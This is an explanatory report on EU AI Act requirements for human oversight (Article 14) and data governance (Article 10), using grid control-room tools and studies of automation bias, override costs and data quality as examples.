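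The fallback also depends on skills that fade without practice. Baum and Laux recall a classic finding that automation often makes the remaining human work more demanding while giving people less practice at it. A grid operator might therefore schedule shifts without the tool, because a manual procedure that nobody has used for two years is not a tested fallback.

Software can also enforce rules about who may take or approve an action. Picault and Goubet want the grid-study assistant that RTE is developing to require an expert's explicit approval for critical actions and to base access on the user's role. People who operate the grid, for instance, should not have tools for changing its structure, which only planners need.

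### A framework from grid, rail and air traffic control

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* comes from AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project whose partners include the grid operators TenneT and RTE and the Swiss railway company SBB. It covers electricity, railways and air traffic, where people control large networks under time pressure, and describes three ways to share the work:

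- **AI-assisted full human control:** the AI system gathers information and may suggest decisions, but a person carries out every action.
- **Joint decision-making:** the person and the AI system can each observe, decide and act, and keep each other informed of what they are doing.
- **Full AI-based control:** the person directs autonomous functions towards a goal, and can return to finer manual control if something fails.

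No single arrangement suits every task, and the framework leaves the choice to each sector and situation. It also gives the interface a larger role than Article 14 does. Besides explaining its output, a tool can let operators explore options, prompt them with questions, or show them patterns in their own decisions. For example, it could tell an operator that they nearly always choose the plan with the fewest switching actions.

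The framework also recommends "hypervision", a single interface for the events and tasks that now reach operators through many screens and applications. This would give operators more time to decide, because those who spend two of their three minutes finding the right screen have only one left for the decision.

The framework calls for a regulatory officer to check whether the final decision complies with set standards. This is feasible for a plan made the day before or for a monthly review, but not for an overload that an operator has to relieve within minutes. Article 14 does not require this check.

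The framework's main example is GridOptions, the control-room tool that offers several plans for relieving congestion. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes how it recommends changes to the way lines are connected at substations, for later the same day or the next day. These changes cost little, but operators underuse them because there are too many combinations to try. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) puts the theoretical maximum at 2^532 layouts for a test grid with 118 substations. An operator can therefore judge the plans on the screen but cannot know whether the tool has missed a better one.

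TenneT's tool shows the advantages and disadvantages of each plan and leaves the choice to the operator. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, list four criteria that reflect how grid operators decide: the worst line loading if any one element fails, the number of switching actions, the time spent away from the normal layout, and "topological depth", a measure of how far the layout departs from normal. A comparison might look like this, with invented numbers and three of the criteria:

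| | No action | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst line loading | 109% | 97% | 86% |
| Switching actions | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Time away from normal layout | None | 2 hours | 9 hours |

Plan A is simpler, but Plan B leaves more margin for error. An operator who distrusts tomorrow's wind forecast might choose B, and one who knows that a switch has been sticking might choose A. A screen that only let the operator accept or reject Plan A would hide this choice. Showing the evidence for and against several options is also meant to reduce blind acceptance and blind rejection.

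According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), GridOptions showed that even simple changes could reduce line congestion by 10 to 20%. But it covered only eight substations in the Dutch grid, and its calculations were too slow for use closer to real time.

The framework paper reports that GridOptions still needs estimates of its uncertainty, robustness and reliability. Without uncertainty estimates, an operator cannot tell whether Plan A's 97% might turn out to be 103%. Operators also cannot enter their own plan and compare it with the tool's plans, and the tool does not alert them when it recommends an action for the first time. It is not integrated with the other control-room software and supports only the first way of sharing work, in which people carry out every action. A full risk assessment that considers the AI Act had yet to be done.

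Other grid operators face similar gaps. The British system operator NESO finds that control-room interfaces for such tools are underdeveloped and that the tools do not connect to the systems operators use to monitor and control the grid. A separate screen can still support oversight in day-ahead planning, when there is time to copy and compare figures. During a disturbance, operators may ignore the tool or, worse, accept its advice without checking it against the current state of the grid.

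### Twenty seconds to accept or refuse

Suppose a power line fails and a neighbouring line is left carrying 118% of its limit. The control-room tool recommends splitting a substation to divert some of the power. The operator has 20 seconds, shown on a countdown, to accept or refuse before the protection system disconnects the second line.

The provider can reasonably argue that this arrangement counts as human oversight. The operator can refuse the tool's recommendation, as Article 14 requires, and the article sets no minimum time for this decision. Oversight measures only have to suit the context, and here the physical system limits how long the operator has to decide.

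But the operator also has to understand the tool's limits and interpret its output. In 20 seconds, a trained person can read the recommendation and glance at the two lines, but cannot run a simulation or think through the alternatives. If they are seeing this action for the first time, all they know about it comes from the tool, so their approval adds no independent check. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone systematically prepared and placed to monitor the process and intervene in ways that substantially reduce the risks. This operator doesn't meet that definition, and the click alone is probably not oversight in the Act's sense.

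It may even do harm by making the operator look responsible. After a blackout, for example, the log would show that a named person pressed "accept". *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports a warning by the legal scholar Fink that an overseer can become a "liability sponge", who absorbs the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

An operator can make a real check in seconds if most of the review happens before a line fails. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* notes that operators of real grids anticipate most congestion and deal with it in advance. In the morning, the tool could show the operator what it would recommend if a particular line failed, next to two alternatives, and the operator could study the plan for ten minutes. If the line fails in the afternoon, the operator only has to confirm that the failed line is the one in the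 plan, that no crew is working at the substation, and that the tool shows no warning about unfamiliar conditions. A trained person can do that in 20 seconds.

The provider also has to decide what the tool does if the countdown ends without an answer. If it does nothing, the second line disconnects and the overload may spread. If it acts anyway, the operator has had only a 20-second chance to veto the plan. Neither default is always safer, so the provider should simulate both for each prepared plan and show on the screen which one applies.

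Some failures will not match any prepared plan. If 20 seconds is too short for the operator to judge such a failure, it would be more honest to automate the action within strict limits than to ask the operator to approve it with a click. Baum and Laux compare this to emergency braking in a car, where nobody can intervene in time but a person may be able to adjust in advance when the brakes engage. Setting limits is probably not enough for Article 14, which requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use. Someone would also have to monitor how the function performs from one event to the next and have the power to tighten its limits or switch it off. The provider would have to show that the function is safe even if the operator catches none of its mistakes.

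A grid operator can test whether its approval step reduces risk by running the countdown in a simulator with a mix of good and bad recommendations. If staff refuse the bad ones no more often than the good ones, the step is not reducing risk, and the provider should not list it as an oversight measure.

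## Whether human overseers catch the system's errors

Article 14 is based on the assumption that human oversight makes high-risk systems safer. This holds only if overseers can tell wrong outputs from right ones, act on what they notice, and do more good than harm when they intervene. Researchers have tested all three conditions, and each fails often enough that providers shouldn't take it for granted.

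Automation bias can lead overseers to accept recommendations they should have rejected, sometimes "even in the face of contradictory information" (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*), while algorithm aversion can make them reject good advice. Article 14 mentions only automation bias, but a useful test has to count both kinds of mistake, because an operator who rejected every recommendation would catch every error but get no benefit from the tool.

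### Telling wrong outputs from right ones

Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can use cases with known answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer, with sources, from an AI system called CORA, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

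In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these cases (64.6%). They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought that none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought that at least one did.

These groups are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so those who had already accepted CORA's answer may have read the sources generously. Still, checking the sources often seemed to confirm the wrong answers it should have exposed.

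The study's counts also imply that in 44 decisions the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong, and that the physician reached the right answer in none of them. People who don't know the answer have little to check the tool against. Grid operators are better placed because they can test a proposed switching action in a power-flow simulation if they have time.

Experience only partly protects overseers from following a system's wrong suggestions. In an older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

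Fatigue may also make people worse at telling when their own judgements are wrong. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, kept 36 trained military personnel awake for 24 hours while they searched sonar scans for simulated threats. When software circled possible targets, the participants detected threats as accurately at the end as at the start, but their confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right. An operator on a night shift could have the same problem when deciding which recommendations to check.

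### Acting on a doubt

People who notice something wrong with a recommendation do not always reject it. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study whose participants were mostly nurses, measured trust separately from behaviour. On average, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones, yet they accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748). They may have done so because the advice looked plausible, saved effort or was hard to verify.

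*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the largest experiment on oversight and discrimination, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers first recruited 528 people in Germany and Italy to play job and loan applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of an invested loan to pay back. They then trained models to predict how well each applicant would do. The "generic" model used gender and nationality among its inputs, while the "fair" model left them out.

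In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between two applicants 12 times. One group decided alone, another had advice from the fair AI, and a third had advice from the generic AI. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants performed. The team told the generic AI group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

That warning made no visible difference, since participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. They did not follow either very much, choosing the applicant the AI preferred only about 55% of the time even when it graded that applicant clearly higher. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, and as a group they earned no more than colleagues who had no AI.

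Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But the advice still changed participants' choices overall. Participants without AI tended to favour women, while those with the fair AI did not. Those with the generic AI, which preferred men and Germans, discriminated against women and Italians. A tool can therefore bias a company's hiring even if recruiters ignore most of its advice.

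Overseers in this experiment largely ignored both the biased AI and the fair one, according to a summary by the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024). The Lab's later summary (2025) stresses that they were just as likely to follow a biased AI as a fair one, which people can easily misread as blind obedience.

The team also interviewed 13 participants, who saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no wish to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer advice on when to override the system. So a recruiter may notice a bias and go along with it because it seems to suit the company, and better explanations on the screen wouldn't change that. The experiment was limited by its stakes of a few euros. The team also did not test its models on a separate set of applicants, so following a real tool might pay less well.

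### When intervention does harm

Suppose a tool makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. The operator who reviews them catches 60 of the errors but also overrides 495 (5%) of the 9,900 correct ones. If each of these 495 overrides leads to a worse decision, the share of good decisions falls from 99% to just under 95%.

Review can still be worthwhile, because mistakes differ in cost. It pays only if a missed error costs more than 495 / 60 = 8.25 times as much as a needless override. The general formula for this threshold is

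o(1 − e) / (c × e)

where *e* is the tool's error rate, *c* is the share of errors that the operator catches, and *o* is the share of right recommendations that the operator overrides. The operator's time raises the threshold further. At two minutes each, 10,000 reviews take 333 hours.

A grid operator may pass this test easily. Needlessly rejecting a switching action might mean spending a few thousand euros to relieve the line another way, whereas a missed error could contribute to a blackout. In hiring, both mistakes usually mean picking the weaker candidate, so they are about equally harmful and this review would do net harm. It could still be justified if the errors it caught were mainly discriminatory.

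The same calculation works for two of the medical studies.

| Case | Wrong recommendations | Errors caught | Right ones overridden | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 100 of 10,000 | 60 | 495 | 8.25 |
| Dermatology questions | 92 of 736 | 31 | 67 | 2.2 |
| Vignettes, mostly nurses | 748 of 1,428 | 374 | 112 | 0.3 |
| The nurses' rates with 1% errors | 100 of 10,000 | 50 | 1,631 | 33 |

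The dermatology figures follow from the counts that Chanda and colleagues report. CORA alone would have been right in 644 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians, who made the final decisions, were right in 608, or 82.6%. They were more accurate with CORA than without it, when they scored 70.8%, but their review still led to 36 fewer correct decisions than CORA's answers alone would have. The physicians' improvement shows that the tool helps people, which is a different claim from the one behind Article 14, that human overseers catch the system's errors.

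The last two rows show the same behaviour at different error rates. Review is clearly worthwhile when half the recommendations are wrong, but when 1% are wrong, it is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least 33 times as much harm as a needless override. People would probably reject less of a better tool's advice, but they might then also catch a smaller share of its errors. A provider therefore cannot apply the catch rate from a study with many errors to a tool that rarely makes them.

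### Simulators for air traffic, and little for the grid

Among well-studied settings, air traffic control is the most similar to a grid control room. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students manage simulated traffic in which 30 pairs of aircraft were on course to come too close. For half the students, the software resolved 24 of these conflicts by itself. For the other half, it only highlighted aircraft that might conflict, and the students decided what to do. The software missed the same six conflicts in both groups.

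The groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved, but students with the automatic solver took 12.1 seconds longer. That delay would use up most of a 20-second countdown on a grid. The students who only had highlighting were faster, but they also intervened more often when there was no conflict, which is a drawback of keeping people involved.

Workload mattered in both groups. Students were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict for each point their workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale. For fatigue, the figure was 1.4. The team failed to reproduce some of its own earlier findings on trust and fatigue, so it would be premature to base a staffing rule on these numbers.

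Studies with professionals are rarer and tend to measure things other than whether they catch the system's errors. Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, put 20 professional controllers through a 24-minute simulation. In the last eight minutes, the software marked some conflicts as handled when it had done nothing about them, a failure that an overseer should catch. But the performance measure combined ratings by the controllers and an expert with reaction times to a pop-up question. It did not include how many of the false markings the controllers noticed.

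Comparable figures for grid and rail operators are hard to find. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* covers work up to September 2025 by AI4REALNET, the EU project on grid, rail and air traffic control. It lists 62 indicators, 12 test scenarios and protocols for measuring workload and trust, but gives no results on how often operators catch the AI's errors. One reason may be that there are few tools to study. The project's framework paper, *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, describes the use of AI decision support in grid control rooms as "still in its infancy".

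### Green's case against oversight rules

Weak oversight may be worse than none if people rely on it. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including 23 proposed or adopted laws. Green found that these documents assume people can oversee algorithms, although most research suggests they cannot do so reliably.

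Green therefore also objects that a rule letting a government use an algorithm as long as a person has the final say makes a flawed tool look acceptable without fixing it. The agency gets a false sense of security, and when the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the decision.

The first part of this objection applies more to the GDPR than to the AI Act. Giving a loan officer real influence over a decision can take it outside the GDPR's restrictions, but a high-risk tool must still meet the AI Act's requirements on data and accuracy.

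Green's point about blame is harder to answer, because the log records which employee approved the decision. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes a 2018 accident in the United States in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The car alerted the driver overseeing it 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages, rather than abandoning human judgement or banning algorithms. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the tool without approval. Public review suits a welfare office better than a grid operator, which cannot publish every weakness of its network, but a regulator could review the same evidence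 in confidence.

### Training, workload and better warnings

Training may not stop people from being misled by a system's errors, although some blame failures of oversight on poor implementation by organisations and recommend better training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice.

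Automation bias, the trial's explanation for the gap, can account for only part of it. The second group had correct advice on all six cases, so a physician in the other group who spotted and ignored every planted error would still have had less help. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. It does show that a provider cannot treat a 20-hour course as proof that staff will catch errors.

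Better warnings look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial with 72 trained physicians and three planted errors in six cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the true benefit could be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. The traffic light helps only if the other models don't share the error. On a power grid, for example, the light might stay green if all the models used data from the same faulty sensor.

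The air traffic simulation provides some support for limiting operators' workload. A control room could cap the number of recommendations an operator reviews in an hour, or hold back the less urgent ones during a storm. But too little work is also a problem, because people who wait all night for a rare failure get bored.

Airports project fictional weapons onto X-ray images of luggage so that screeners have something to find. Badea, de Rooij and colleagues (2025), in *Gamification in Automated Air Traffic Control*, tried the same with fictional aircraft, which participants had to steer by hand while software controlled the real traffic. Participants reported better concentration and less boredom, but some found the extra aircraft distracting. The team wants the method tested with professional controllers first. Grid operators would be wise to wait for those tests too, since a fictional overload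 on a live screen could distract from a real one.

### Testing the person and the tool together

Even with these measures, it is still necessary to check whether oversight works for a particular tool and its users. While lawmakers were negotiating the Act, ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, proposed testing human oversight and not relying on it where the tests show that it fails to prevent harm. Article 14 contains no such rule, but Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics that they set in advance. These could include the share of errors that overseers catch and the share of correct recommendations that they override.

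A test of whether overseers catch a system's errors has to include enough errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. Of 5,264 diagnoses made with AI, 477 (9.1%) were right where the same pathologist had been wrong without it. This is good evidence about the overall accuracy of pathologists working with AI. But the AI was wrong in only 120 cases, so there is much less evidence about whether pathologists catch its mistakes. A provider therefore needs a trial with realistic error rates to measure the overall benefit, and one with planted errors to measure how often overseers catch them.

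To tell whether overseers catch errors, someone also has to know which outputs were wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this is often disputed. In hiring, for example, the provider and the deployer may disagree about what a fair choice is, so they cannot agree on whether an overseer showed automation bias. The paper concludes that expert testimony is the only workable way to prove such bias for now. Grid forecasts are easier to judge because the operator can compare them with the actual flows the next day.

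### From the laboratory to the control room

Errors are far more common in experiments than in a working control room. The researchers made 3 of 6 recommendations wrong in the trials with trained physicians, and 12 of 40 in the main part of the mammography study. If a grid tool is wrong once in 100 recommendations and an operator sees 20 per shift, the operator encounters an error once every five shifts on average. After months of good advice, the operator may be much less suspicious than a volunteer who encountered an error ten minutes ago.

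Other differences could make real operators better than volunteers at catching errors. Operators know their own grid, work with colleagues who may question a decision, have separate alarms, and face consequences if the power fails. Nobody can tell from the existing studies which of these influences is stronger, so operators in a control room could catch more or fewer errors than volunteers do in a laboratory.

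Measuring the catch rate in live operation is slow. To estimate a rate of about 60% to within ten percentage points, a grid operator needs roughly 90 errors. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong, that means 9,000 recommendations, or 450 shifts, which takes five months at three shifts a day. By then, a seasonal retraining may have changed the errors that operators need to catch. Engineers also have to work out afterwards which recommendations were wrong, including the rejected ones, whose effects they can only simulate.

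## Data quality and data governance

Operators see a tool's output but not the data behind it. If the training data contain no ice storms, a forecast during an ice storm may look as plausible as any other, and even an attentive operator could accept it. Article 10 of the AI Act therefore sets requirements for the data that providers use to build and test high-risk systems. These requirements start to apply with the other high-risk duties, in December 2027 for Annex III systems.

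### What Article 10 covers

Article 10 covers training, validation and testing data. A model learns from training data. Engineers use validation data to tune settings that the model does not learn, and testing data to measure its performance independently before it goes on the market. If a high-risk system does not learn from data, only its testing data have to comply. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* points out that the article applies whether or not the data are personal, so a provider has to govern transformer temperature readings as well as loan applications.

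The second paragraph lists eight matters that a provider's data governance must cover. The table follows Osborne Clarke's text of the amended article. The example questions about the control-room tool are invented.

| Point | Subject | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Design choices | Does the model need readings every minute or every 15 minutes? |
| (b) | Collection and origin of the data, and the original purpose if they are personal | Which sensors measured the flows, and who maintained them? |
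| (c) | Preparation, such as labelling, cleaning and aggregation | What did engineers put in place of missing readings? |
| (d) | Assumptions about what the data measure and represent | Does "demand" include power from rooftop solar panels? |
| (e) | Availability, quantity and suitability | Are five winters enough? |
| (f) | Examination for possible biases | Are warnings less reliable in rural districts with few sensors? |
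| (g) | Measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases | Would extra sensors close the difference? |
| (h) | Gaps that prevent compliance, and how to address them | If two lines have never failed at once, should the provider simulate it? |

Assumptions are easy to overlook because they seldom appear in the data. Suppose a home uses 3 kW while its solar panels produce 2 kW, so the meter reads 1 kW. A model that treats this reading as the home's demand will underestimate demand on the next cloudy day, even though every reading in the data set is correct.

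Point (f) covers only biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, which is narrower than the statistical meaning of bias. The article emphasises cases where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. For example, a maintenance tool might send inspectors to the districts it ranks as most at risk. The faults they find there enter the training data, and the tool then ranks the same districts even higher. A grid operator can break this loop by also inspecting a small random sample of cables each year.

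### Good data for what?

Article 10(3) requires that, for the system's intended purpose, the data be relevant and sufficiently representative and have as few errors and gaps as possible. Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026) observe in *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* that engineers typically aim for as much precision as they can get, whereas the law requires accuracy that is sufficient in context.

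The quality of a data set depends on what it is used for. Ten years of hourly national demand data may be ample for forecasting tomorrow's national peak but useless for warning about a problem on one power line in the next ten minutes.

Article 10(4) adds that the data must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used, to the extent that the purpose requires. A model trained in a region where air conditioning makes demand peak on hot afternoons has learned little about a region that heats with electricity in winter. Behaviour can differ even between neighbouring towns if residents of one charge their cars at 2 a.m. on a cheap night tariff.

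A provider can also narrow a tool's intended purpose until the data fit it. This is legitimate if the sales material and the instructions both state the limit and the tool is still useful within it. If a provider excludes rural networks in a footnote and then sells the tool to a rural network operator, the data still do not fit the tool's actual use.

### A test set with too few heat pumps

Suppose a network company buys a model that forecasts household demand for the next day. Heat pumps warm 20% of the homes in the company's area but only 5% of those in the provider's test set. The average forecast error is 12% for homes with heat pumps and 4% for the others.

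- Error in the test: 0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 4% = 4.4%
- Error in service: 0.20 × 12% + 0.80 × 4% = 5.6%

The provider's 4.4% error figure is correct for the homes it tested, but the company's actual error is more than a quarter higher. If the contract allows an error of up to 5%, the model passes the test but fails in use. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) explains that test scores do not indicate real performance unless the test set represents the data the system will receive in use.

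The provider can correct the reported figure without new data by weighting each group by its share of the service area. The corrected figure would still depend on very few homes, because only 50 homes in a test set of 1,000 would have heat pumps. If the error has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across these 50 homes, the 12% is uncertain by about 2.2 points either way. With 200 heat-pump homes, the uncertainty would be half that.

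Weighting does not improve the forecasts either. To improve them, the provider probably needs training data from more homes with heat pumps. It can add this data as a separate data set, because Article 10(3) allows several data sets to meet the standard in combination.

The same model could suit a different company. If *p* is the share of homes with heat pumps, the error in service is 4% + 8% × *p*. A company with heat pumps in 8% of its homes would see an error of 4.6%, which is within the limit. The error would exceed the limit if the share passed 12.5%.

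Even the correct average understates the problem on a cold evening, because heat pumps all respond to the same weather. The errors for these homes therefore tend to go in the same direction and add up at the local transformer, while errors for other homes partly cancel out.

A demand forecast like this is probably not high-risk, so Article 10 would apply only if the company gave it a safety function, such as automatic load shedding. The company itself would then probably be responsible for the test set.

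### Faulty readings and a changing grid

Meter data contain many errors. Liang (2026), in *Validated Data Onboarding for AI Demand Forecasting on U.S. Building Meter Data*, compiled error rates from field studies. Smart-meter systems in use typically miss 3 to 4% of readings. In one British research panel, 17.2% of the expected half-hourly readings never arrived, and 7.2% of the expected daily readings were probably in the wrong unit.

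Liang then planted faults in a year of training data from twelve US buildings and tested next-day forecasts against clean data from the following year. Faults in 108 of 105,408 hourly readings, about 0.1%, raised the error of one common type of model by 86%. Some faulty readings were 100 times too high. All twelve buildings shared one model, so these readings also worsened the forecasts for other buildings. When software found and repaired the faults before training, the error returned to its original level.

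A provider could truthfully describe the damaged data as 99.9% correct. But a few very large errors can do more harm than many small ones, so the share of correct values is weak evidence that data are free enough of errors.

Cleaning data can also make forecasts worse. The first version of Liang's software removed 22,033 readings, of which only 19 were planted faults. It flagged one meter's coarse steps as a stuck sensor and discarded 97.9% of that meter's readings for the year. It also discarded readings from hours when buildings really were idle. Forecasts based on the cleaned data were 25% worse than forecasts based on data with the planted faults left in. Liang fixed this by adjusting the checks to each meter's history. The experiment is small, but any provider can copy its design by training a model on clean, damaged and repaired data and comparing the results.

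A sensor that drifts slowly is harder to catch than one that fails outright, because each reading looks normal. *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (2026) recommends redundant sensors and checks for consistency between them. The power entering a substation must equal the power leaving it, apart from small losses. If the sensors show 640 MW coming in and 610 MW going out, at least one of them is probably wrong, and readings from the other ends of the lines can help engineers find it.

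Correct readings can also become misleading when the grid changes. Suppose two identical parallel lines carry 300 MW each, and the operator builds a third. Each line now carries 200 MW, but a model trained on the old records will still forecast 300 MW and warn of overloads that cannot happen. The provider therefore has to store the network layout with every measurement. It can then use a power-flow simulation to calculate the flows that past demand would have produced on the new grid, instead of discarding years of data.

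### Sensitive data and Article 4a

Checking whether a tool works less well for a group of people requires knowing who belongs to the group. This is difficult when membership depends on special categories of personal data, such as health, ethnic origin or religion, because the GDPR generally prohibits processing them. Age, sex and income are not special categories, so testing by any of them requires only compliance with the ordinary GDPR rules.

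The original AI Act made an exception in Article 10(5), but only for providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment replaced it with Article 4a. These providers may still process special categories where strictly necessary to detect and correct the biases covered by Article 10(2), if they meet all six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and the provider uses state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
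- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The provider deletes the data after correcting the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
- The provider's records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

Article 4a(2) extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. They must meet the same conditions, and the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They are not obliged to look for such biases. In a recital, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union justify the extension by noting that deployers can also cause bias, and that it can arise in systems that are not high-risk, such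 as some tools that score applications for public permits.

Article 4a is in Chapter I of the Act, which already applies. According to the recital, providers need to be able to do this work lawfully while they prepare for the high-risk duties.

The extension could matter to a network company whose tool selects homes for temporary disconnection. The company needs health data to find out whether the tool too often selects the homes of people with medical devices. The old exception covered only the tool's provider, who may know nothing about the residents. The company can now run the check itself if it meets the conditions.

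Two of those conditions will be awkward in practice. Because no other party may access the data, the company apparently cannot send them to the vendor or an outside auditor. It could run the test on its own computers and share only the results for each group. The deletion rule works better for a single correction than for a model retrained on new data every season, because each retraining can bring the bias back and the company would then have to collect the data again.

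### The privacy of household load curves

Half-hourly energy readings from one home are personal data even if they contain no special categories of data. They can show when the residents get up, leave for work or go on holiday. Wang and colleagues identify a tension here between the AI Act, which requires complete data, and the GDPR, which limits personal data to what is necessary.

Adding together the demand of several homes protects residents' privacy but can hide the groups that a provider needs to test. If the network company adds up the demand of 50 randomly chosen homes, the provider cannot separate homes with heat pumps from those without. If the company calculates a separate total for each group, the provider can still compare errors between the groups without seeing any single household's demand curve.

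The vendor could also send its model to the network company instead of receiving the data. The company would then train or test the model on its own servers. Recital 69 of the Act, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), mentions technology that brings algorithms to the data without transmitting or copying the raw records.

### Records, tests and monitors

A provider can start with a data sheet, a short document that describes where a data set comes from, how engineers prepared it and what its known weaknesses are. *TechOps* (2025) offers a template based on Articles 10 and 11, which a team can fill in without knowing every model that will use the data. The sheet is therefore reusable, but it cannot show whether the data suit a particular purpose. For each tool, the provider also needs a comparison between the data and the intended setting. In the heat-pump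 example, one line of the comparison would read "5% in the test set, 20% in the service area".

A lineage record links each version of a model to the versions of the data used to build it, and those data to their sources and processing steps. Suppose an engineer discovers in March that one substation has been reporting kilowatts as megawatts since October. With a lineage record, the team can look up which models were trained on those readings and retrain only those. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* includes a check on dataset versions and changes to data structure, such as a new unit in a column.

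Many teams lack such records. Wang and colleagues surveyed 185 people who work with data for machine learning in the EU, and 41% reported a lack of documentation as a challenge. Only missing critical values were more common, at 43%, while 30% reported biased data. The researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts and online groups and asked about daily practice, not compliance, so these figures do not show how many systems would fail Article 10. Reconstructing a data set's history afterwards can be like detective work, as the title of a related study of practitioners, *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), suggests.

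Subgroup tests measure the error separately for each group that matters. On a grid, these groups include districts, weather conditions, network layouts and kinds of household. The provider should choose the groups before seeing the results and make sure that each has enough data to measure its error.

Article 9 requires providers to set "probabilistic" acceptance thresholds in advance, so a single target for the average error is probably not enough. A better threshold for the household forecast might require 95% confidence that the error is below 8% in every group that makes up at least 5% of homes. The forecast would fail this test for heat-pump homes even if its average error were acceptable.

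Once the tool is in use, a drift monitor compares new data with the development data. For the household forecast, it could track the share of homes with heat pumps, the rate of missing readings and the error in each group. An alarm may require retraining the model, but if the cause is a faulty sensor, the sensor needs repair, and retraining on its readings would make the forecasts worse. The deployer often controls the input data while the provider controls the model, so their contract should state who watches the monitor and who acts on an alarm.

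### Attempts to measure compliance

Assessors who examine these records and tests may still disagree about whether the data comply. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *AIReg-Bench*, used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems. Three people with legal training then rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely each excerpt was to comply with one article of the Act. Of the five articles in the study, the raters disagreed most on average about Article 10, slightly more than about Article 15 on accuracy and robustness.

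One excerpt describes a traffic-safety tool with a problem similar to the one with the heat pumps. Outlying districts contain about 35% of the road network but account for less than 12% of the incident reports, and the tool underestimates the risk there. The fictional provider measured the gap, reweighted the data, tried synthetic data without success and warned users about the weakness. The three experts scored the excerpt 2, 3 and 3. The expert who gave the 2 decided against a lower score because Article 10 has "few brightline requirements". A real provider that documents its data gap just as openly cannot be sure how an authority would judge it.

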